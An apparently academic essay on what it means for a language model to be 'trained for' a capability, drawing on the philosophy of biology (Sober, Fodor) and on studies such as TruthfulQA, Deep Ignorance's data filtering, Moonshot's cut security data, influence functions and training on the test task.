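Rewarding a behaviour is therefore not enough to produce it. This is compatible with the objective-level view, because a model can be trained for something without learning it, just as someone can train for a marathon and fail to finish. In that sense, the objective trained all the Pythia models to finish repeated lists, including those that never learned to. But the view can't explain why only some of the smaller models could do it. The ten runs of a given size had the same objective, body of text and developers, so finishing lists was equally "trained for" in all of them, in any of the three senses, and the difference between the runs that learned it and those that didn't came from chance.

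## Whether what training produced was what it selected for

Models don't always learn the behaviours that training rewards, and they can also learn behaviours that it didn't reward. The small networks that learned to match a's and b's often kept matching them after impossible prompts, even though their responses to those prompts could not have affected their loss. Philosophers of biology face a similar problem with evolution, since some traits spread because they help organisms survive, and others only because they accompany traits that do.

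### A toy that sorts balls

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difference with a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984; quoted in the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?*, 2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the disc above. When a child shakes the toy, each ball falls until it meets holes too small for it, and only the smallest balls reach the bottom.

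Suppose the smallest balls are all green and the others are not. Every ball at the bottom is then green. In Sober's terms, there has been *selection of* green balls but no *selection for* being green. The selection was for being small, because a ball's size determines whether it gets through. If someone painted the small balls red, they would still end up at the bottom.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait if the organisms that have it survive and reproduce better, on average, than those that lack it. There is selection for the trait if having it *causes* them to do better. So a trait can spread without any selection for it, even if it does some harm. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, gives the example of genetic hitchhiking, in which a useless or harmful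 gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome.

### From balls to weights

Natural selection works on a population, but training adjusts a single network. Training selects among the many small changes it could make to the network's weights, and the loss on the current batch of text determines which changes it makes.

Sober's distinction, applied to training, gives a stricter version of the objective-level sense. A behaviour is trained for in this sense only if it improved the model's predictions of the training text, and the resulting fall in the loss helped move the weights to the values that produce the behaviour, or helped keep them there. A *by-product* is a behaviour that training produced even though the behaviour itself did not lower the loss. Like a hitchhiking gene, it may even raise the loss slightly if it came with something that lowers the loss by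 more.

The letter-matching networks show how this can happen. Suppose a single weight, w, affects two behaviours: adding the right number of b's after prompts like "aaab", which occur in the training text, and doing the same after "abaa", which can't occur there. Call the strengths of these behaviours u and v. The slope of the loss L with respect to w is then

dL/dw = (∂L/∂u) × (du/dw) + (∂L/∂v) × (dv/dw)

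Each product multiplies the effect of a behaviour on the loss by the effect of the weight on that behaviour. Impossible prompts never occur in training, so ∂L/∂v is zero, and so is the second product. Training therefore changes w only because of u, but v also changes if dv/dw isn't zero. Matching letters after "abaa" is like being green in that training can produce it without selecting for it.

In the original objective-level sense, a behaviour counts as trained for if it lowers the loss, however the model came to have it. Arora and Goyal's unseen combinations of skills can count as trained for in that sense, but they are by-products in the stricter sense because they never came up in training.

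Training selects for skills that matter only as a means to something else, so they are not by-products. Nolfi describes a robot hand that learned to turn and shift objects while training to solve a Rubik's cube, and calls skills acquired in this way side effects. But the hand could not have solved the cube without turning it, so training selected for that skill. Anthropic also uses the term more loosely than the definition here when it calls its models' security skills "byproducts", since skills that nobody aimed at could still have lowered the loss or raised the reward.

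### Hearts that pump and thump

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Most biologists would say that evolution selected for pumping and not for thumping, although every heart that pumps also thumps. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argue in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that no statement of this kind is true, not only that the evidence is hard to get.

As Sober reconstructs the argument, selection for pumping alone would imply that pumping would have spread without thumping if the two had come apart. Something has to make that true. It could be an agent who wanted pumping, since a person can want one of two things that always come together. Or it could be a law about which traits selection favours. But natural selection has no mind, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on the circumstances. On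 this view, there was selection of animals that pump and thump, and nothing about selection itself singles out the pumping. (Fodor later denied that the book says this, and said its main thesis was that there can't be a *theory* of selection for traits.)

Sober replies that "selection for" is a causal claim, and that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that people can discover causes. In their own example, someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient is the cause by trying the whisky without ice and then iced water. Biologists can test hearts the same way, at least in principle, by muffling the noise while the blood keeps flowing, or stopping the flow while the noise continues. If two genes always occur together, researchers can disable each in turn and then both. The people running these experiments are using their minds to study a mindless process.

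Fodor had already conceded something similar about the toy. In an earlier version of the argument, which Sober quotes, Fodor imagines a filter with round holes and a batch of marbles in which all the round ones are red. Fodor writes that the filter's structure determines that it sorts by shape rather than color. No mind or general law is needed, and Sober asks why mechanisms in nature couldn't settle what is selected for in the same way.

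Sober's position is the stronger one, and the case for it is even stronger for language models. The training loss is a formula, so anyone with the training text can calculate what the loss would have been if the model's predictions had been different. Nobody has such a formula for the fitness an animal would have had with different traits. The loss calculation doesn't depend on what the developers wanted, so selection for a behaviour is also distinct from the designer-intent sense.

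Fodor's objection has some force when two descriptions of a behaviour fit all the training text equally well. For example, the questions used to train Zhao and colleagues' question-forming models fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one. Training selected for getting those questions right, but the loss did not depend on how a model handled sentences where the rules disagree. So there is no good reason to say that a model was trained to follow the grammatical rule rather than the simpler one, even if it does follow the grammatical rule. Its answers to sentences where the rules disagree are by-products, whether right or wrong.

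### Separating two behaviours in a network

The whisky test has two counterparts for a network. The first is to disable the mechanism that produces the behaviour and measure the loss on the original training text again. If the loss doesn't rise, the mechanism wasn't helping the network predict that text, at least not at that point in training.

If the loss rises, we still need to know why. The attention patterns that let the Pythia models finish a repeated list presumably help wherever text repeats, so disabling them could raise the loss even if none of the increase came from lists. Biologists have the same problem when a gene has two effects, since knocking it out removes both. To find the cause, we can measure the loss separately on passages where the behaviour could help and passages where it couldn't.

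A mechanism's use can also change during training. Sober defines an adaptation by its past, as a trait that evolved because there was selection for it. A mechanism might have lowered the loss early in training and then become redundant when the network learned a better method. Disabling it at the end would wrongly suggest that it had never helped. Researchers can avoid this mistake by disabling the mechanism in copies of the network saved during training, though the copies may be billions of tokens apart.

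Researchers can also change the data and train again. To check whether the toy sorts by colour, someone could add some large green balls and see where they stop. Similarly, researchers can remove the passages where a behaviour lowers the loss and keep those that reward whatever usually comes with it. If the new network still acquires the behaviour, the behaviour doesn't need its own reward.

That result wouldn't prove that the behaviour was a by-product the first time. Direct reward and learning something related might each have been enough to produce it, in which case removing one would leave the other. Changing the data also changes what training selects for, whereas disabling a mechanism leaves the training text as it was, so it is best to try both.

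### What an internal state is for

Philosophers also use selection to explain why some things have functions. According to the selected-effects theory, the heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it, which explains why there are still hearts. Thumping isn't a function of the heart, even though hearts do it reliably, because it doesn't explain why there are still hearts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies this theory to language models.

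They want to know whether anything inside a model trained only on text can be about the world, or whether people merely interpret it that way. On their account, an internal state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the text. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because others have told them about it.

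The second condition is harder to meet. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success at that depends on what is in the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for further functions whose success depends on the world, and they find the clearest case in post-training. When people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, training the model to give the preferred answers selects for internal states that help it get facts right.

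Sober's distinction means this argument needs a qualification, because the people ranking answers can only reward those that *seem* true to them. If they check the facts, an answer's truth causes their approval, and the approval causes the reward, so there is selection for truth. If they don't check, there may be selection only for sounding right. True answers might still become more common if they usually sound better than false ones, but they would then be selected without there being selection for truth, as with the green balls.

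The same point applies to pretraining, where predicting a true statement lowers the loss only if somebody wrote it. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about whether next-token prediction alone can be enough. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, but it developed an internal record of where the pieces were. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research showing that such records affect the moves a model predicts. A record of the board helps predict the next move, which is a good reason to think training selected for it.

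Games are a favourable case, because a few rules determine which moves are legal, and a model that has learned them can rule out most wrong predictions. It is less obvious that predicting ordinary text selects for states that track, say, the weather. The post also warns that what a model tracks may not match human concepts at all. This could be true of addition, since GPT-3 and similar models did better with common numbers than with rare ones. They may have lowered the loss by learning something that gives the same answers as addition only for sums people often write.

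Since functions depend on history, two identical models can differ in their functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained one. It would give the same answers, but they argue that its internal states would have no functions and that none of its answers would count as mistaken. Even a little further training would start to change that.

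Whether or not they are right about mistakes, the coincidence shows that whether a model was trained for something depends on how its weights got their values, so testing the finished weights alone can't establish it. The lucky model could add, and this ability would lower its loss on any page of sums, even though nobody had trained it to do anything.

### Two kinds of false answer

GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) argues that these two errors have different causes. GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough, and no part of the training objective favours 14812 over the right answer. But people often write that broken mirrors bring bad luck, so a model has a lower loss if it predicts the superstition where people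 would write it. The paper calls a false answer that is likely in the training distribution an *imitative falsehood*.

In the stricter sense, then, GPT-3 was trained to repeat the superstition but not to give the wrong product. Training may still have rewarded some features of the wrong product. A number is a much better guess than a word after two numbers and a multiplication sign, and GPT-3 also got the first digit right. Training that selects for giving a number, and perhaps for getting it roughly right, can leave the remaining digits wrong.

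The distinction implies that larger models, which fit their training text better, should make fewer mistakes like the multiplication error but repeat more imitative falsehoods. Lin and colleagues tested this with 817 questions designed to draw out imitative falsehoods, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The most truthful model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

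The way the researchers chose the questions could have produced this pattern. They had tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and thrown out those it consistently got right. The remaining 437, more than half of the final set, might exploit some quirk of that model, such as trouble with unusual phrasing. Three checks count against this explanation. The GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend, although the researchers had not used them to filter the questions. Rewording the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it an ordinary trivia or common-sense question, the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

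The scoring also favoured small models, because an answer counted as truthful if it avoided saying anything false. The smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. Larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a vague answer couldn't help, but no model did significantly better on that version than random guessing.

These results make it likely that many of the false answers were imitative. The checks are better at ruling out problems with wording than with meaning, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't show whether training rewarded the falsehood in the kind of context where the model produced it. The standard prompt began with ordinary trivia questions, and text that starts that way may not often continue with a superstition. GPT-3 could have learned the superstition about mirrors from pages of folklore,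 where it is easy to predict, and then repeated it in a quiz. In that case, training selected for the claim in the folklore, and its appearance in the quiz is a by-product.

The difference affects how to fix the errors. More pretraining should reduce the multiplication errors, because each one still increases the training loss. It won't remove a falsehood that helps the model predict its training text. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend changing what the model learns from, for example by fine-tuning it on truthful answers. If the problem is a by-product, changing the prompt may be enough, and a prompt that encouraged truthfulness did improve GPT-3's score.

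### Quartz

By-products still depend on selection, because they come along with something that was selected for, but some properties involve no selection. For example, squeezing a quartz crystal produces a voltage across it because of the way its silicon and oxygen atoms interact. Krakauer and colleagues write that this property was "never a target of design, learning, or selection", though their own account of emergence is about simpler descriptions of a system, not about its training.

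Very little of what a trained language model does is like this. Before training, a network gives some tokens slightly higher probabilities than others because its starting weights are random. Nobody chose those differences, and no loss favoured them. But after training on trillions of tokens, even a behaviour that never lowered the loss depends on weights that training adjusted for other reasons. Matching letters after an impossible prompt therefore resembles the colour of the small balls more than the voltage across the quartz.

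Quartz can also be selected later. Watchmakers use it for its electrical properties, which explain why a watch contains quartz but not why quartz has those properties. Similarly, when developers train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on benchmarks, a by-product of pretraining that raises the scores can help explain why that version was released and another deleted. The developers have then selected for a behaviour that the loss did not select for, even if they never looked at which behaviour made the difference. Anyone who says a behaviour was "selected for" therefore has to specify which process selected it.

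## What happens when the relevant data is removed, traced or equalised

The most direct way to find out whether a model needed certain text to learn an ability is to train it again without that text and check whether it still has the ability. If it does, the rest of the data must have been enough. Training a large model twice takes a lot of compute, so researchers also use two methods that take less. One is to estimate which documents a finished model's answers depend on. The other is to give every model the same training on a task and see whether the differences between models remain.

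### Filtering out a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The control model trained on unfiltered text. For the strictest filter, the researchers used another language model to list key terms from documents on the dangerous topics, then dropped every training document containing at least two of them. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in a short midtraining phase. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model got the same number of tokens.

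O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions on background knowledge that is harmless in itself. The control model got about half of them right. Random guessing would score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could do nearly as well as the control without knowing the subject. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores in unrelated subjects hardly changed.

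The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they lacked the facts rather than the ability to read about the subject and use what they read. A model that knows how to add can work out 347 + 286 without having seen that sum, but a model that has never seen Oslo mentioned with Norway can't work out the capital from what it knows about other countries. Training data that is only related to an isolated fact does little to help a model produce it.

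O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics. These models picked up the facts far more slowly than models that had already learned them and then had post-training to suppress them. Even further training on unrelated text quickly restored the knowledge in the suppressed models. A low score can therefore mean that a model never learned something or that post-training has hidden it, and further training helps to tell which.

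The filtered models may still have been capable of learning the facts. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out roughly 47 billion tokens, about 150 times as many as the researchers put back, though much of the removed text must have been only loosely related to the questions.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents on the same topics so that they contained false information. They expected training on these documents to lower the filtered models' scores further, but it often raised them. False statements shouldn't teach true answers, and the researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit weaknesses in the test. A higher score after someone adds data doesn't always mean that the model has learned what the test is supposed to measure.

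The filter removed exact answers, rewordings, background reading and a good deal of harmless biology all at once. This is the main limitation for deciding what counts as training data for an ability, because the control model learned from some of that material but the experiment can't show which parts.

### Filtering out part of a skill

Moonshot similarly removed security-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters released in October 2026, to limit misuse of its public weights. It then compared the model with a version trained with that material, using its own test of turning real software flaws into working attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks and the other version 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

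Moonshot seems to have removed data only from the later stages of training. Kimi's launch post calls K3.1 Pro "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, places the cuts in midtraining and reinforcement learning. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed data from the reinforcement learning tasks and from "the training corpus", which could be taken to mean all the training text. But Moonshot apparently didn't repeat K3's pretraining, so both versions of K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had already learned about software flaws.

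Even with the cuts, the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. This somewhat supports Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview, that general progress in coding and reasoning also improves security skills. But the 9.5-point difference is larger than it looks so near the top of the scale, since the released model failed exactly twice as many tasks as the uncut version. Some security material may also have got past the filter.

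Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the same post's report that Moonshot traced the skill partly to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, since somebody had chosen those tasks. They may have been a few among hundreds of kinds, and may have been meant to teach defence, but Moonshot had still aimed at some security skill in the uncut version, in the designer-intent sense. It aimed at less in the released model, which still scored 81%.

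Filtering had a much smaller effect here than in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that a model can draw on general programming to find flaws, but has nothing similar to draw on for an isolated fact. But Moonshot's model is also about 400 times larger and started from a model that had already finished pretraining, and either difference could matter as much.

### Programming without computers

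Filtering by date avoids having to decide which documents are relevant to a skill, because text written before the skill was invented can't demonstrate it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They also trained a second model, with the same architecture and the same amount of computing, on modern web pages.

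One of their tests was programming in Python, which first appeared in 1991. They gave a series of old-text models and their modern twins the problems in HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote to measure Codex. The prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The score was the share of problems that a model would get right at least once in 100 attempts. This is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt at a problem has a 63% chance of passing it.

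The old-text models still did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly with size and training. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. For the most impressive one, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoder, and did so by copying the encoder and changing a plus sign to a minus.

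Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copied the encoder with small random changes would also produce the minus sign occasionally. It would help to know how often the model changed that sign and how often it changed something else. Either way, the prompt contained nearly all of the Python, and the model had learned to pick up a pattern from examples during pretraining.

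Old text also differs from web text in that machines transcribed it from scans, often badly. In a controlled comparison, models trained on raw machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Poor transcription could therefore explain some of the gap in programming, but probably not most of it, because talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy. It did worse on knowledge, but about half of that gap disappeared when the researchers dropped questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930.

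The filter also let some later text through. Talkie can give facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, although Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction". Some later documents are misdated, and some old books have modern introductions. This text might occasionally mention computers, but it is unlikely to contain enough Python to teach a model to program.

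These results count against the strongest claims on both sides. The models wrote a few correct programs without having been trained on any code, so a model can go beyond the tasks in its training text. But they didn't go far beyond those tasks, and GPT-3, whose developers hadn't trained it for programming either, had been trained on text from the web. Larger models trained on old text might do better, and Levine and colleagues are planning some.

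### Counting numbers

A model's developers can also leave the training text unchanged and ask which parts of it mattered, most simply by counting how often relevant items appear. Razeghi and co-authors (2022) compared models' accuracy at sums with how often the numbers in those sums appeared in the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites that study among several which found that models reason better about problems that resemble common ones in the data.

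Counting shows that frequency matters, but not why. A model that remembered answers would do better with common numbers because it would have seen more sums containing them. A model that had learned a method would also do better with common numbers if it carried out the method less reliably on numbers it had rarely seen. To tell the two apart, we need to know which documents an answer depends on.

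### How influence functions work

Measuring exactly how every training document affects a model's output would require removing one document at a time, retraining the model and comparing the results. An *influence function*, an old tool from statistics, avoids the retraining by estimating how the output would change if one document had counted slightly more in training.

Suppose first that the model has a single weight, w, and that training has found the value where the average loss J is lowest. The slope of J there is zero. Now give one document, whose own loss is L, a small extra importance ε. The new lowest point is where the two slopes cancel out:

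J′(w) + ε × L′(w) = 0

Near the old minimum, the slope J′ is about H × Δw, where H is the curvature of the loss and Δw is how far the weight has moved. So

Δw = −ε × L′(w) / H

If f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to some answer, then the answer's log-probability changes by about

f′(w) × Δw = −ε × f′(w) × L′(w) / H

The influence of the document on the answer is this quantity divided by ε. For example, if H is 4, L′ is −2 and f′ is 3, the influence is 1.5, which is positive because increasing the weight makes both the document and the answer more probable. If increasing the weight made one more probable and the other less probable, the influence would be negative. If the loss curved more steeply, the document would have less influence, because moving the weight would raise the loss on the rest of the training text faster.

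With many weights, L′ and f′ become lists of slopes and H becomes a table with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute. Ruis and colleagues therefore used an approximation that treats the layers as independent and leaves out the attention weights. The omission is significant because Baherwani and colleagues found that learning the right attention patterns was most of what some small models needed to acquire a new skill.

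### Which documents teach a model to calculate

Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Ranking all the pretraining text for a single question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens each. They calculated how much each passage influenced the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones per model. A typical factual question was how tall the world's highest mountain is. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, or solving simple equations, and the models wrote out their working.

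They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential passages. These passages contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. The final "21" in the example above apparently didn't come from a page that gave the same sum and its answer.

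A passage that influenced one mathematical question tended to influence others that needed the same method with different numbers. This held for three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for factual questions, each of which mostly had its own set of passages. For most questions about slopes, the hundred most influential passages included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. Code was much more common among the most influential passages than in the data as a whole.

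Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and were applying them to new numbers. They also found that individual passages usually had much less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. This second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can depend strongly on a kind of passage even when each passage has little influence. If the training text contains a million worked sums, removing one changes little, since the model could learn nearly the same thing from the others, but removing all of them could still be disastrous. The overlap between questions is better evidence for procedures, since a store of separate answers wouldn't produce it.

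The choice of questions also favoured this conclusion, because Ruis and colleagues used only kinds of mathematical problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time. Models may well fall back on remembered fragments on harder problems, which would fit Razeghi's findings about frequency.

Influence scores are estimates, and the researchers checked them by removing data. They removed the most influential documents from a smaller set used for fine-tuning and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. This check wasn't feasible for pretraining. They also calculated influence only for pretraining text, although the models that answered the questions had also been instruction-tuned, which could have taught them some of the method.

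Influence functions partly supply the method that Rogers and Luccioni said was missing, but only for people with access to the data and a lot of computing power. Influence functions also can't prove that an answer was absent from the training text, because an answer that isn't among the most influential passages in a sample may still be in the text that nobody examined.

### Giving every model the same practice

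Outsiders usually can't remove or trace a company's training data, because they don't have it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, avoid this problem by giving all the models plenty of training on a task before testing them, since some might already have been trained on it and others might not.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish training on the test *task* from training on the test *data*. A developer who adds thousands of multiple-choice questions to the pretraining text hasn't leaked any exam, but the model will be better at multiple-choice exams. Developers can also do this indirectly, by trying several mixtures of text and keeping the one with the best benchmark scores. The researchers regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

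They tested 56 pretrained models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy expected from guessing and C is the compute used in pretraining. The constant c marks the point where scores start to rise above chance, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers were starting to describe this kind of practice in their reports, and 0 for older ones. So θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute.

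At first, the newer models were ahead by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference between older and newer models was small and not statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance level to well above it.

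This could have happened because the fine-tuning suited older models better for some unrelated reason. To check, the researchers fine-tuned copies of older models only. The copies outperformed the originals by about as much as newer models had outperformed older ones, and the gap disappeared when the researchers then fine-tuned both groups. This makes their explanation convincing, but it remains an inference because most of the newer models' pretraining data is secret.

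Changing the format of the questions gave more evidence that the newer models were mainly better at multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more. The standard tests for two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, don't show the model the options but check which answer it gives the highest probability. Newer models had no clear advantage on these tests. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large advantage, which disappeared after the models were trained on the multiple-choice questions collected for MMLU. The newer models' advantage on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers ran it without showing the options.

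### What happened to the jumps

The same practice changed the scale at which abilities seemed to appear. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near chance until pretraining used about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly the amount for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the amount for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of pretraining compute explained 63% of the variation between models before the practice and 95% after it. GSM8K showed a similar pattern.

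In one version of their abstract, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that reported cases of emergence "largely vanish" after this adjustment. In another, they write that these cases disappear gradually, which fits the results better. Training on more practice questions moved the threshold for emergence to smaller and smaller models, but even 64,000 questions didn't remove it entirely.

The finding also helps explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found in exam scores. That threshold remained when they used a smoother scoring method, as did the jump on MMLU when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used one. At that point, models may be learning, among other things, how to connect a question with a lettered list of options. This fits Zhao and colleagues' unsuccessful runs, which failed because the models couldn't produce any of the four letters.

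Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model already has or teach it a new one. For MMLU, it more likely revealed an existing ability, because practice questions from other benchmarks contain few of the facts needed for the exams, and because the advantage depended so much on the format. For GSM8K, 600,000 mathematical problems could easily have taught small models some new mathematics. If so, the adjustment compares how well models learn from practice, which is useful to know but different from what they had learned in pretraining.

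The method also needs a large supply of practice material, which many tasks lack. It is easy to find 100,000 multiple-choice questions, but nobody has a comparable amount of material for the unusual abilities that people most often call emergent.

### How close the data had to be

The studies bear on different rungs of the ladder, which is one reason their results look so different.

| Closeness of the data | What the studies found |
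|---|---|
| Same item | Passages with the answer often influenced the factual answers that Ruis and colleagues traced, but almost never the mathematical ones. |
| Same task | In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, practice with other questions moved the MMLU threshold to models that had used about a seventeenth of the computing. |
| Another format | Newer models' advantage on ARC and HellaSwag appeared only when the questions listed the options. |
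| Component skills | Passages showing how to calculate a slope influenced answers about other slopes. Levine and colleagues' models had read about numbers but not about code, and could write only the simplest programs. |
| Usefulness only | None of the studies isolates this rung. |

Neither O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter nor Moonshot's cuts fit a single level. The filter removed material at every level, from the facts themselves to loosely related background. Moonshot removed security material from the later training stages but kept general coding tasks, so the released model could still learn component skills from those tasks, in addition to anything left from K3's pretraining.

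The bottom rung is the hardest to test in real text. Isolating it would require removing every sum, invoice and explanation of carrying from the training data, but keeping the stories in which a shopper puts the boots back because the total is too high. No filter could do that reliably on trillions of tokens. Testing it on a small model trained on invented text, like the ones Huang and colleagues used for their planted tasks, would be more practical.

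## Which meaning makes an emergence claim informative

Suppose someone ran that experiment and a small model learned to add from stories about shoppers, without ever having seen a sum. People could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether the model was trained to add, if they used "trained for" in different senses. It was trained to add in the objective-level sense, because being able to add lowered its loss on the stories, but not in the data-level sense, unless stories count as close enough to sums. No further experiment would settle this, because the disagreement is about what to call the result. But we can still ask which sense makes it informative to say that a model can do something nobody trained it to do.

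### Three tests for a claim

A claim that a capability was not trained for should pass three tests. First, the claim must be one that could be false, since a statement that holds for every capability doesn't help us understand any one of them. Second, people must be able to get evidence of whether it is true. Third, if it is true, it should change what we expect of the model or its developers. The claim that GPT-3 learned to add on a Tuesday could be false, and OpenAI's training logs might show whether it is, but it fails the third test because the answer wouldn't change what anyone expects of GPT-3 or OpenAI.

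Whether the claim could be false can depend on which sense is meant. As an invented example, suppose that of 100 useful capabilities of some model, 1 is untrained in the objective-level sense, 30 in the data-level sense (where "close enough" means the training text has examples of the same task), and 90 in the designer-intent sense. Nobody has counted, and the real numbers could be quite different.

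If p is the share of capabilities that are untrained, the entropy of the yes-or-no answer is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is the same entropy as before, but for two outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary, and measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The entropy is the average amount someone learns from the answer if they know p but nothing else about the capability.

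| Sense | Untrained, out of 100 (invented) | Learned from "untrained" (bits) | Learned from "trained" (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-level | 1 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Data-level, same task | 30 | 1.74 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Designer-intent | 90 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

With these numbers, the data-level answer gives about eleven times as much information as the objective-level one and nearly twice as much as the designer-intent one. Learning that the developers didn't aim at a capability gives only 0.15 bits, because that was already the best guess.

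The data-level figure depends on the standard of closeness. If only the same test item counted as training, perhaps 99 of the 100 capabilities would be untrained, and the entropy would fall to 0.08 bits. It would fall to about the same level if training included any text that the skill makes easier to predict. The entropy is highest, at one bit, when the standard splits the list in half, but that isn't a good reason to choose it. A driving examiner who failed exactly half of all candidates would get one bit from each result, but the results might not show which candidates can drive.

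Entropy also doesn't measure how much an answer matters. A smoke alarm that sounds on one day in a thousand has an entropy of about 0.01 bits a day, but people install it for that day. A useful capability that did nothing to lower the loss would be a rare and important find, because it would mean the loss is a poor guide to what training produces. If the 90 capabilities that developers didn't aim at included one that could help someone make a weapon, that one might matter more than the other 89.

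### The addition claim in three versions

Written out in full, "GPT-3 was not trained to add three-digit numbers" becomes three different claims.

| Sense | Precise claim | Is it true? | What to expect if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-level | Being able to add three-digit numbers did not lower GPT-3's loss on its training text. | Almost certainly not | Further training on such text gives GPT-3 no direct reason to get better at addition. |
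| Data-level | Fewer than 1% of the test sums appeared in the training text in either of two common forms. | Yes | GPT-3 can solve other new sums of the same kind. |
| Designer-intent | OpenAI chose no text, task or reward in order to teach GPT-3 to add. | Probably | OpenAI may not have checked how well GPT-3 adds. |

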